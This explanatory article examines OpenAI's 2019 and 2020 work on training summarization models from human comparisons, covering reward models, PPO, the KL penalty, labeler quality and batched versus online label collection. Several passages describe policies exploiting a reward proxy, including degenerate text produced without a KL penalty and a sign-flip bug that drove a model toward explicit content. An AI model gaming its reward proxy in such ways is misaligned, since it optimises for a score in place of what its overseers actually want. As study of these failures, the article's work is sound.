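# Batched human feedback in OpenAI's 2020 summarization work and the failures that remained

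## How a model learns to summarize from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its output. Researchers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a second model to those choices, and use that model's scores to train the first. OpenAI developed the method for text in two summarization projects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected judgments during training and got models that mostly copied sentences from the source text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected judgments in large batches between training runs and supervised the labelers far more closely. The labelers preferred the new models' summaries to the original human-written ones. Some failures remained. For example,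 training past a certain point made the summaries worse.

### The task, and why OpenAI asked people

Both projects used the TL;DR dataset, about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, posts from forums that a general reader would struggle to follow, and posts longer than 512 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.) They also kept only posts whose reference summary, the one written by the poster, was 24 to 48 tokens long, because longer summaries can cover more and they did not want length to decide which summary looked better. That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

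One of the shorter posts comes from a 20-year-old man about to go on what he calls his first ever date. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, they plan to cycle to the beach, and he wants to know what to bring. In the reference summary, he is terrified and going on a first date after three years in a relationship. The summary from a model trained only to imitate such summaries mentions the girl and the beach but omits that this is his first date. The summary from the model trained on human feedback includes the first date, the cycling and his nerves.

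Ranking these summaries requires judging what matters in the post, which the standard automatic score does not measure. That score, set out in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the word sequences and word pairs that a machine summary shares with human-written ones. Shuffling a summary's sentences hardly changes the score. When Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with people's choices between summaries, the two agreed about 57% of the time on pairs from models trained by imitation. On pairs from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

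The usual objective for training a model to imitate human-written summaries raises the probability of the reference text, but it doesn't distinguish an invented fact from an unexpected synonym. The model also learns to imitate the reference summaries that are poor, as some are.

OpenAI wanted summaries under 48 tokens that were as good as possible in the researchers' own judgment. A good summary was one that gave someone who read nothing else an accurate picture of the post. The researchers could not compare tens of thousands of pairs themselves, so they paid labelers to do it. The labelers could not score a million summaries during training, so a reward model did. Errors can enter both when labelers stand in for the researchers and when the reward model stands in for the labelers.

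### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from the supervised baseline, a GPT-3-style language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to predict the reference summaries. The main experiments used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

The first step is to collect comparisons. A labeler gets a post and two summaries of it and chooses the better one. The summaries may come from the supervised baseline, from a model already trained on feedback, or from the post's author. By the end of the project, OpenAI had 64,832 comparisons.

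In the second step the researchers fit the reward model. They take a copy of the supervised baseline and add a final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Training then lowers this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Say the summary that the labeler preferred scores 1 higher than the other. Then σ(1) is 0.73, the reward model's prediction is that a labeler would choose that summary 73% of the time, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Equal scores give a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the labeler chose the summary that scored 1 *lower*, the loss is 1.31. (In 2019 labelers had picked the best of four, and the loss compared four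 scores in the same way.)

Each comparison changes the reward model in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. If the model gives one summary a 95% chance of being preferred, a label choosing that summary has almost no effect, and a label choosing the other has about nineteen times as much. A labeler's mistake on an easy pair therefore changes the model much more than a correct label would.

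The formula uses only the difference between two summaries' scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its result. At the end of training, the researchers therefore shift the scores so that the reference summaries average zero.

When a reward model gives a summary a 73% chance of being preferred, people may not prefer it 73% of the time. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the 2020 work with open models and plotted their reward models' accuracy against the score gap. Accuracy rose with the gap but did not match the predicted percentages well. They suspected this was because the test data mixes summaries from 241 different pairings of models, while the training data has only 47.

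### Training the policy against the score

The third step trains the policy, the model that writes the summaries. The policy starts as another copy of the supervised baseline. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the finished summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. An episode consists of one post, one summary and its score, and each of the main 2020 runs used a million episodes. Because this step needs no reference summaries, OpenAI could use a larger pool of 287,790 posts.

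The algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. A separate network called a value function runs alongside the policy and estimates the final reward at each token. If a summary does better than the estimate, PPO raises the probabilities of the tokens that led there, and it lowers them if the summary does worse. PPO's distinguishing feature is that it limits these changes. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, the method compares each new probability with the old one and removes the incentive to move their ratio outside a narrow range. Huang and colleagues set that range at 0.8 to 1.2.

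That brake works on one update at a time. The smaller 2020 model went through nearly two thousand batches of 512 summaries, and small steps add up. To limit the total distance travelled, OpenAI put a second brake into the reward itself:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces summary y for post x, the denominator is the same probability under the supervised baseline, and β scales the deduction. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the baseline to produce some summary, the logarithm is 4.6. The main runs used β = 0.05, which makes the deduction 0.23.

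The average of that logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its baseline, in units called nats. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was 18 nats from its baseline, so its KL penalty averaged 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. The larger policy was 14 nats from its baseline, so its penalty averaged 0.7.

A divergence of 18 nats means that a typical summary was tens of millions of times more likely under the policy than under the baseline (e¹⁸ is about 66 million). Spread over 48 tokens, this is a factor of less than 1.5 per token. The penalty is also modest. An increase of more than 0.9 in the average score outweighs it, and a gap of 0.9 corresponds to a predicted preference of 71%.

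The penalty at this strength is weaker than it looks. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best policy under such a reward multiplies each text's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), where r is the text's reward score, and then rescales. With β at 0.05, a summary that scores just 0.1 above a rival becomes about 7 times more likely relative to it than under the starting model, and one that scores 1 above becomes nearly 500 million times more likely. If the 2020 policies stayed fairly close to their baselines, it was probably partly because training stopped long before reaching this optimum. In a 2019 test with a known reward, PPO was still well short of the optimum after two million episodes.

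Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the output, because a policy trained only to maximize score could collapse into one style of answer. It also keeps the summaries close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In an example from the 2019 paper, a model was trained without the penalty to continue stories in a way that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. Given one passage, it produced two continuations that both began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

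### Why scores become less reliable on unfamiliar text

The choice of how to collect labels depends on the second reason. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the project, describes the reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences", trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Policy training then changes what the summaries look like, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, which is called distribution shift.

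Suppose the baseline's more detailed summaries are usually better. A reward model can then predict most of the labelers' choices by scoring detailed summaries higher. A policy trained on that score will add more and more detail from the post, until the summaries are too dense to follow. Labelers never compared summaries this dense, so nothing in the data corrects the reward model, and it keeps scoring them highly.

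More labels of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model can't match human judgment everywhere, so training brings it close where there is data and accepts errors elsewhere. The best fit for the baseline's summaries is therefore generally not the best fit for a later policy's, even with unlimited comparisons.

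They tested the idea on the TL;DR task by retraining the reward model on the same comparisons, with more weight on summaries that the current policy was more likely to produce. For a one-billion-parameter policy, the share of summaries that beat the reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. A larger reward model, not a person, judged the summaries. Much of the gain seems to come from another change, measuring the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original baseline. In single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Distribution shift therefore looks like a real cause, but these numbers make it hard to tell how large its effect is.

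The 2020 data have a similar ambiguity. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 70.8% of pairs from the smaller supervised baseline, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the larger policy trained on feedback. Some of this drop must come from the second set being harder to judge, because labelers also agreed less with one another on it, about 60% of the time against 69% on the first. The reward model may also be less reliable on the second set.

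The problem persists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, teaches the same combination of reward model, PPO and KL penalty and lists distribution shift as a central concern. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises researchers to check any improvement with tests independent of the reward model used in training.

### Online, offline and batched collection

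The direct remedy is to ask labelers about the new summaries. What differs between the three modes of collection is when that happens.

| Mode | Before policy training | During policy training | After policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, in the 2019 sense | Labels on the initial model's samples; one reward model | No new labels; reward model fixed | End |
| Online | Labels on the initial model's samples; first reward model | A steady flow of labels on the current policy's samples; periodic retraining of the reward model | End |
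| Batched | A large batch of labels; first reward model | No new labels; reward model fixed | A new batch that includes the trained policy's samples; a new reward model from all labels so far; another round |

Offline collection is the simplest method, but it doesn't correct for the policy's shift away from the labeled text. Online collection follows the policy closely, but labeling, reward modeling and policy training all have to run at once. Ziegler and colleagues used online collection for their main summarization models and concluded that batched collection was the right middle ground. With batched collection, the policy can still move away from the labeled text within a round, and only the KL penalty limits this. Between rounds, the researchers have time to inspect the labels before using them for training.

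The two papers use the word "offline" differently. In the 2019 paper, it meant that labelers judged only samples from the initial model. Stiennon and colleagues write that they "transition entirely to the offline setting", but they describe alternating between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining, which the 2019 paper called batched. The 2020 labelers therefore compared thousands of summaries from a policy trained on feedback, which the older meaning of "offline" would exclude.

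## The 2019 online system and why it was abandoned

When Ziegler and colleagues began OpenAI's first summarization project, earlier work suggested that people had to keep giving feedback during training. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had used human comparisons to train programs on video games and simulated control tasks. In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. On Pong, the trained player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which could make rallies extremely long. The reward model had captured only part of the game's real reward. The researchers concluded that feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Ziegler and colleagues initially expected the same to hold for text, so they collected labels during training.

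### How the system ran

The policy started as GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters that OpenAI had trained on web text. For their main models, Ziegler and colleagues used it directly, without first training a supervised baseline. They cut each text to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end and let the model write up to 75 more tokens. The texts were Reddit posts and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, whose reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights from the news sites.

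Labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Each request contained one text and four summaries, and the labeler returned the number of the best summary. Showing four spread the effort of reading the text over more summaries. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label. But two good labelers could use the scale quite differently, and scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's new output. It was also hard to tell good work from bad, because if most scores were 7 or 8, a labeler could pass the checks with a simple strategy.

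Training lasted 2 million episodes. Before the nth episode, the system needed this many labels:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the final total. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000. Halfway through, the inner bracket is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so three quarters of the other 50,000 labels should have been collected. With the first 10,000, that makes 47,500.

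| Episodes | Labels due |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | 31,875 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,500 |
| 1,500,000 | 56,875 |
| 2,000,000 | 60,000 |

Most of the labeling therefore happens early. In this example, one new label is due every 20 episodes at the start and every 40 at the halfway point.

If the labels fell behind schedule, the system paused training. To make pauses less likely, it sent another batch of requests whenever the total sent was below l(n) + 1,000, so that at least 1,000 requests were always waiting for an answer. Halfway through the example, the system would need to have sent at least 48,500 requests and received 47,500 answers. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), an answer typically took about 30 minutes.

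The system trained the reward model once before the first episode and retrained it 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, it discarded the old reward model, put a new output layer on GPT-2 and made a single pass through all the labels so far. In the example, it would retrain about every 2,500 labels and finish 15 of the 19 retrainings by the halfway point. The last would come after about 1.55 million episodes, leaving the remaining 450,000 or so to run against a fixed reward model, so even the online system had a long stretch without correction.

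At a steady rate, the system showed labelers two summaries from the initial model and two from the current policy, to track how often they chose one of the policy's. It also added these labels to the training data. To measure how often labelers agreed, it sent 5% of requests to five labelers each. The reported totals count each of those five labels separately, so 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different sets of summaries.

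For the offline comparison, Ziegler and colleagues set N₀ equal to N, so all 60,000 labels came before policy training.

### Models that copied

To compare two models, Ziegler and colleagues had each model summarize the same 1,024 texts. Three labelers then chose the better summary of each text, following the same instructions as in training, and the model chosen by the majority won that text. The table gives the share of texts won by the online model with 60,000 labels.

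| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Supervised baseline, then trained on 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human-written summaries almost every time on Reddit posts, but it lost to a copying rule that involves no learning, because it had become a copier itself. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. In the reference summaries, only 1% and 3% of sentences, respectively, appear word for word in the source.

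One news article was about a solar-powered plane stuck in China. The reference summary explains that the flight was meant to prove the power of renewable energy. The model's summary consists of two passages copied from the article, one about the plane's grounding and one about a stopover in Chongqing that had stretched from one night to two and a half weeks. Both are true and relevant, but neither gives the purpose of the flight.

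The model copied selectively. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". For news articles, the rate fell from 78% overall to 1.4% when the article opened with a short label and a colon. Ziegler and colleagues call the models "smart copiers" for this reason. They also note that GPT-2 skipped such openings before any training on human labels, so the reward model may not have caused the skipping.

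Copying had one advantage, which was accuracy. The authors read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those that made only statements the text supported. The 60,000-label model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised baseline and 6 on each for GPT-2 without further training. The supervised baseline paraphrased, but it often swapped people's names or combined sentences into something false. Thirty texts is a small sample (26 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 95%), but the difference between 26 and 8 is too large to be chance.

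### Why labelers chose the copies

The simpler of the paper's two explanations is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to choose a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and to penalize summaries for information that was not in the text. They had no instructions about copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and the copied summaries were accurate. Labelers chose those summaries, and training produced more of them.

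This doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to the reference summaries. Labelers chose the first three sentences over the reference for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The researchers disagreed with those choices because they found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labelers were saving time, since spotting a copied sentence is very easy and checking a paraphrase takes careful reading. OpenAI inferred this shortcut, "if the summary copies, then select it", from the labelers' choices.

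The inference now looks doubtful for the news articles. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully, and those labelers still rated the first three sentences of the articles above the reference summaries, at 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Some of the difference came from length, because the three sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length. In 20 of 143 judgments that the researchers sampled, the labeler had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the news site had written its highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable, and the 2019 labelers may have been reasonable about many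 of the news articles too.

The Reddit posts are better evidence of a shortcut. In 2020, trained labelers gave simple copying low ratings on TL;DR, while the 2019 labelers had almost always preferred it to the reference. But the two studies used different references. Stiennon and colleagues kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens, and found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. Ziegler and colleagues mention no such filter, and their models' summaries were 55 to 75 tokens long. Some of the references that lost in 2019 were probably just too short.

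The amount of copying also depended on the starting model. A model that started from the supervised baseline and was then trained on 60,000 labels with the same online system copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. The reason isn't obvious, because the two starting points copied at nearly the same rate on Reddit posts, about 3% of sentences for the supervised baseline and 4% for GPT-2. The model that copied less was also much less accurate, with accurate summaries for 11 of 30 Reddit posts and 20 of 30 news articles, and labelers usually preferred the model that copied more.

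Some of the drop in copying between the two projects may have come from starting all the 2020 policies from a supervised baseline, rather than from the change in how OpenAI collected labels.

### How often labelers and authors agreed

After the experiments, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 requests per task that five labelers had answered, and two of the authors answered each one. The tasks were TL;DR and a simpler one, continuing a book passage in a positive and happy way. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same one of four samples as best.

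| Who chose | TL;DR | Positive continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 61% ± 5 | 62% ± 5 |
| An author and a labeler | 38% ± 5 | 44% ± 5 |
| Two labelers | 46% ± 2 | 38% ± 2 |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |

In the paper's table, labelers agreed with one another on TL;DR 46 ± 2% of the time and with the authors 38 ± 5% of the time. That would fit labelers sharing a standard the authors did not hold. But the main text gives 46% on TL;DR and 38% on positive continuations as the rates at which authors agreed with labelers, and these are exactly the table's figures for pairs of labelers. Either the table or the text must be wrong, and if it is the table, the apparent shared standard could disappear. The difference on TL;DR is small in any case, since the two ranges in the table are only one percentage point apart, at 43% and 44%.

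A more serious limitation is that all 100 requests showed summaries from the initial model, which seldom copied. OpenAI's main complaint was about labelers' choices among copied summaries later in training, and these figures do not measure agreement on those choices. The figures also cannot be compared directly with the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers that OpenAI reported in 2020, because that figure comes from choices between two summaries, where guessing would give 50%.

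Even the researchers who designed the task, and were trying to do it honestly, agreed on the best of four summaries only 61% of the time, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Often every summary had some fault, and people weighed the faults differently. If one summary left out the main point and another got a name wrong, two careful readers could choose differently. Because careful people also disagreed, careless labelers were hard to spot. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

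### What online collection cost

The first two of the three problems that Ziegler and colleagues list made the online system hard to debug. Everything ran together in one distributed system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. It was also hard to work on one part of the machine learning at a time. To find a fault, the team would often switch to offline training, fix it, and switch back until the next fault.

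Those two problems slowed the researchers down. The third affected the data, and they believed that data quality was the limiting factor in their results.

Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted labelers, who produced a large set of test questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions in with the real requests it sent to freelancers, and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. This took time, because a freelancer had to answer enough test questions to show a pattern of poor answers. Meanwhile, the freelancer's other answers were going back to OpenAI, so the system might already have trained a reward model on some of a poor labeler's answers by the time Scale identified that person.

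If 1,000 requests were outstanding and each took half an hour, about 2,000 labels would arrive every hour, and the system in the example above would train a new reward model roughly every hour and a quarter. Each reward model was trained from scratch, so deleting a bad labeler's answers would keep them out of the next one. But deleting them would not undo the policy's training against the earlier reward model, and labelers would next see summaries written by that policy.

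The test questions became less useful as training went on. Their summaries came from the initial model, so at first they looked like the real requests. Once the policy had changed, a freelancer could tell them apart, and could in principle take care over the test questions and rush through the rest. Ziegler and colleagues do not report that anyone did. But even an honest freelancer's score on the test questions was weak evidence of how that person judged summaries made of copied sentences.

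Scale put significant work into adapting its checks to the fast turnaround, but quality was still hard to maintain over a long run. OpenAI often noticed a decline only after training had finished, sometimes well after. OpenAI blames this for its failure to catch the labelers' preference for copying in time to correct it.

Another fault came from a code change that reversed the sign of the reward in a model meant to write cheerful continuations. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Training now favored whatever labelers disliked most. Labelers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it ended. They suggest giving labelers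 a way to stop training, like the cord that halts a Toyota production line.

### Whether online collection produced better summaries

Ziegler and colleagues call online collection necessary for their best summarization results, but their evidence is weaker than that claim. They report in the introduction that labelers preferred the online model to the offline one on 71% of Reddit posts, but their results table lists 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles.

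With 1,024 posts, either figure is too far above 50% for the choice of posts to explain it. The larger uncertainty is how much one training run differs from another. Repeating a run with human labelers was expensive, and the paper's other comparisons suggest that the differences between runs were large. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against the one with 30,000. On news, the 60,000-label model lost narrowly to the one with 15,000. Doubling or quadrupling the labels should not make a model worse. If luck can produce a 60–40 result in the wrong direction, a 64–36 result in the expected direction isn't very convincing, although it helps that both datasets favored the online model.

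The ROUGE scores are no clearer. On an average of three versions of the measure, the online model beat the offline one by 11.2 to 11.1 on Reddit posts and by 28.7 to 25.6 on news. According to a footnote in the paper, the news gap may be largely noise. The online model trained on 15,000 labels scored 29.6 on news, higher than the one trained on 60,000.

The votes also came from the same pool of labelers whose preferences the authors distrusted. The online system had asked them about the policy's own copied summaries throughout training, so its model had more opportunity to learn what they liked. Winning their votes could mean better summaries or a closer fit to a shortcut. The authors also report that the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate when they read them. That would be a real defect, but they give no count.

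Finally, the offline model did not get the main benefit of offline collection, which is that labeling can take days and someone can check the labels before training starts. The team had expected to need online collection, so Scale gathered the offline labels under the same fast turnaround. The experiment therefore tested whether labeling newer summaries helps when both sets of labels are equally hurried, and it could not show how slower, more carefully checked labels would have done.

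On the writing-style tasks, online collection made no visible difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models tied at 50–50 on positive continuations, and the online model won 52–48 on vivid descriptions. These tasks seem to need very little data, since offline models trained on 20,000 labels did barely better than those trained on 5,000.

### The proposal to collect labels in batches

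Ziegler and colleagues end by proposing batched collection, which alternates between labeling and policy training instead of running both at once. Each batch could take much longer than half an hour, which would make quality control easier. If something went wrong, the researchers could work on the reward model by itself. Human labels are too expensive for the dataset to grow large, so they could also retrain the reward model from scratch on all the labels collected so far. They could also choose the most informative summaries to label in each batch.

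The OpenAI researchers had not tried this on summaries. They cite as support *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), in which researchers varied how many conversations a dialogue model held between updates. The model learned about equally well with small and large batches, but the task was much more restricted than summarization.

Later experiments support the idea that updates can be occasional. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers, varying how often they updated the model that generated the answers to the latest version. On a set of math problems, accuracy was 53.7% when the initial model generated all the answers, 58.7% when the generator was updated at every step and 58.9% when it was updated every 100 steps. On open-ended instructions,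 with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 53% with no updates, 83% with updates at every step and 82% with updates every 10 steps. A fixed reward model or an automatic answer checker ranked the answers throughout, so the results are evidence about how new the samples need to be, but not about how often people need to label them.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the choice OpenAI faced, comparing offline and online collection with a periodic method that works much like batching. After every 25,600 choices, the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far, then used that policy to generate the answers for the next choices. With the same number of choices, the periodic and online methods both did much better than the offline one. Shorter periods work better, the researchers write, but require more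 retraining. With earlier online algorithms, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches, and the researchers had to change the update rule to prevent it. Their best online method, which also picked the pairs of answers the reward model was least certain about, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000.

All of those choices came from a large reward model used in place of people. It produced them immediately and time pressure could not affect them, so the experiment could not reproduce the label-quality problems that led OpenAI to abandon online collection.

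## What each round of labels contained

OpenAI moved to batches for the 2020 project but only loosely followed the cycle proposed in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues kept changing how they collected data and trained models as labels came in. They had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to send to labelers, and picked "what seemed best at the time in the spirit of exploratory research". They believe a simpler, more systematic procedure would probably have given the same results.

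The paper's appendix has enough detail to reconstruct the rounds. It covers four generations of reward model, each trained on all the comparisons collected up to then. For each generation, it lists the pairings that labelers judged, such as a reference summary against a summary from a particular supervised baseline, and the number of comparisons for each. It gives no totals, so the totals here are sums of its rows.

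### Four generations of reward model

The table divides each generation's new comparisons by where the summaries came from. The reinforcement learning column covers comparisons in which at least one of the two summaries came from a policy trained that way. The best-of-N column covers the remaining comparisons in which at least one summary came from best-of-N sampling.

| Reward model | References and supervised baselines only | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning | New comparisons | Total so far |
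|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 | 0 | 10,790 | 10,790 |
| Second | 26,932 | 4,192 | 0 | 31,124 | 41,914 |
| Third | 438 | 2,194 | 2,599 | 5,231 | 47,145 |
| Fourth | 2,490 | 2,993 | 12,081 | 17,564 | 64,709 |

The last total is 123 short of the 64,832 comparisons that the paper states, a difference of 0.2%.

Best-of-N sampling is a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew N summaries of a post from a supervised baseline and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This needs no further training and changes the output only mildly. The KL divergence from the baseline is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512.

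The first round was close to what the 2019 paper called offline collection. All the model-written summaries came from one supervised baseline with 750 million parameters. Half of the comparisons were between a baseline summary and the reference, and half were between two baseline summaries.

Almost half of the final dataset came from the second round. Most of that round repeated the first round's design with a new 1.3-billion-parameter baseline. It also included best-of-8 summaries picked with the first reward model, and the first summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter baseline. By the end of the round, OpenAI had collected 65% of its comparisons, none of which involved a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

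The small third round included summaries from a policy that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning against the first reward model, although the researchers were already using the second to pick best-of-N summaries in the same round. The appendix lists no policy trained with reinforcement learning against the second reward model, so the project had four generations of reward models but only three of policies.

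In the fourth round, 69% of the new comparisons included a summary from at least one of three new policies, all trained against the third reward model. The next table shows the strength of each policy's KL penalty, its final distance from its baseline, and the number of comparisons that included its summaries.

| Policy size | Trained against | Penalty strength β | Distance from baseline (nats) | Comparisons |
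|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | First reward model | 0.35 | 1.8 | 2,599 |
| 1.3 billion | Third reward model | 0.10 | 3.8 | 2,500 |
| 1.3 billion | Third reward model | 0.07 | 9.4 | 4,904 |
| 1.3 billion | Third reward model | 0.05 | 19.0 | 4,677 |
| 1.3 billion (final) | Fourth reward model | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 6.7 billion (final) | Fourth reward model | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0 |

The first of these policies had a penalty seven times as strong as the final ones and ended only 1.8 nats from its baseline, not much further than best-of-8 sampling. OpenAI then weakened the penalty step by step, so the fourth round gave the reward model labels on mild, moderate and heavy optimization.

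### What the mixture could teach a reward model

Of the 64,709 comparisons, 44% include a reference summary, 41% pair two summaries from the same model, and 15% pair summaries from different models.

PPO training depends on ranking the current policy's possible summaries correctly, and comparing two summaries from that policy gives direct evidence for this ranking. But the reward model also has to score summaries correctly relative to those from other stages of training. If every comparison showed two summaries from the same policy, labelers might rank a cautious policy's summaries against each other, and a heavily optimized policy's summaries against each other, without ever indicating which policy wrote better. The reward model's comparison of the two policies would then have to be extrapolated from whatever features the two sets of summaries share.

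The 2020 data contain little direct evidence on that last question. No labeler compared summaries from two different policies trained with reinforcement learning. Of the 9,581 comparisons involving the two policies furthest from the baseline, 8,293 were between two summaries from the same policy. In the other 1,288, which make up 2% of the dataset, a labeler compared a summary from one of these policies with a reference, a best-of-N summary or a summary from a supervised baseline.

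Old labels also outnumbered new ones because OpenAI kept all earlier comparisons. Comparisons involving reinforcement learning dominated the last round but made up only 23% of the fourth reward model's data, up from 5.5% of the third's. OpenAI would have needed about 35,000 more of them to raise their share to half.

Keeping the old labels was still sensible because they were expensive and each new policy started again from a supervised baseline, so the reward model had to score baseline-like summaries before anything unusual. A team could also keep every label but give more weight to those for summaries that resemble the current policy's writing, as Ackermann and colleagues later did.

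### Why the final policies had no labels

The appendix lists no training comparison that includes a summary from either final policy. OpenAI trained both policies against reward models that had not been trained on labels for those policies' summaries. Labelers judged the two policies only after training was finished, and they preferred the smaller one's summaries to the references 61% of the time.

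Every batched scheme ends with a policy that has not been trained on labels of its own outputs. Suppose OpenAI had sent the final policies' summaries to labelers and trained a fifth reward model on the results. The new labels would not have affected any policy unless OpenAI trained another one against that model, and the new policy's summaries would then have had no labels. The 2019 online system had a shorter gap of the same kind, because it stopped retraining its reward model before policy training ended.

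Another round of labels can narrow the gap if the new policy writes much like the previous one. This seems to have happened with the smaller policy. The third reward model's data included only one policy trained with reinforcement learning, which was 1.8 nats from the baseline, and the most heavily selected best-of-N summaries were at 3.2 nats. OpenAI used that reward model to train a policy that ended up 19 nats from the baseline. The fourth reward model's data included 4,677 comparisons involving that policy, and the final policy trained against the fourth model ended up 18 nats from the baseline.

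However, KL divergence measures only how much a policy differs from the baseline, so two policies can both be 18 or 19 nats away and write quite differently. If the fourth round of labels corrected some of the third reward model's mistakes, training against the corrected model should have led to different summaries.

The labels covered the larger policy less well than the smaller one, because every reinforcement-learned policy in the training data had 1.3 billion parameters. The only summaries from 6.7-billion-parameter models came from supervised baselines, and they appear in 4,847 comparisons, or 7% of the total. Labelers still preferred the larger final policy to the smaller one by a clear margin. The missing labels therefore did not do enough harm to cancel the benefit of size at this strength of optimization, though they could have done more harm if the policy had been optimized further.

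### Checking whether labelers had changed

Another weakness of building a dataset over several rounds is that labeling standards could shift as OpenAI hired new labelers and the existing ones gained experience. Stiennon and colleagues call this labeler drift. It is a particular problem when the policies are changing too. If labelers became more tolerant of dense summaries just as the policies began to write them, researchers could not tell from the labels alone whether the summaries had improved or the labelers had become more lenient.

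In most batches, the researchers included comparisons between a supervised baseline's summaries and the reference summaries, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. The baseline and references stayed fixed during training, so a change in that rate would suggest a change in the labelers. The 2019 system had compared its initial model with the current policy. That comparison was useful for measuring progress, but it could not distinguish a better policy from a more generous labeler.

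OpenAI found that the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise, but the check could have missed a small drift. The third round added only 438 comparisons between its new 1.3-billion-parameter baseline and the references, so chance alone can move the measured rate by nearly 5 percentage points in either direction. The fourth round added 1,335 comparisons using its own smaller baseline, which reduces the margin to just under 3 points.

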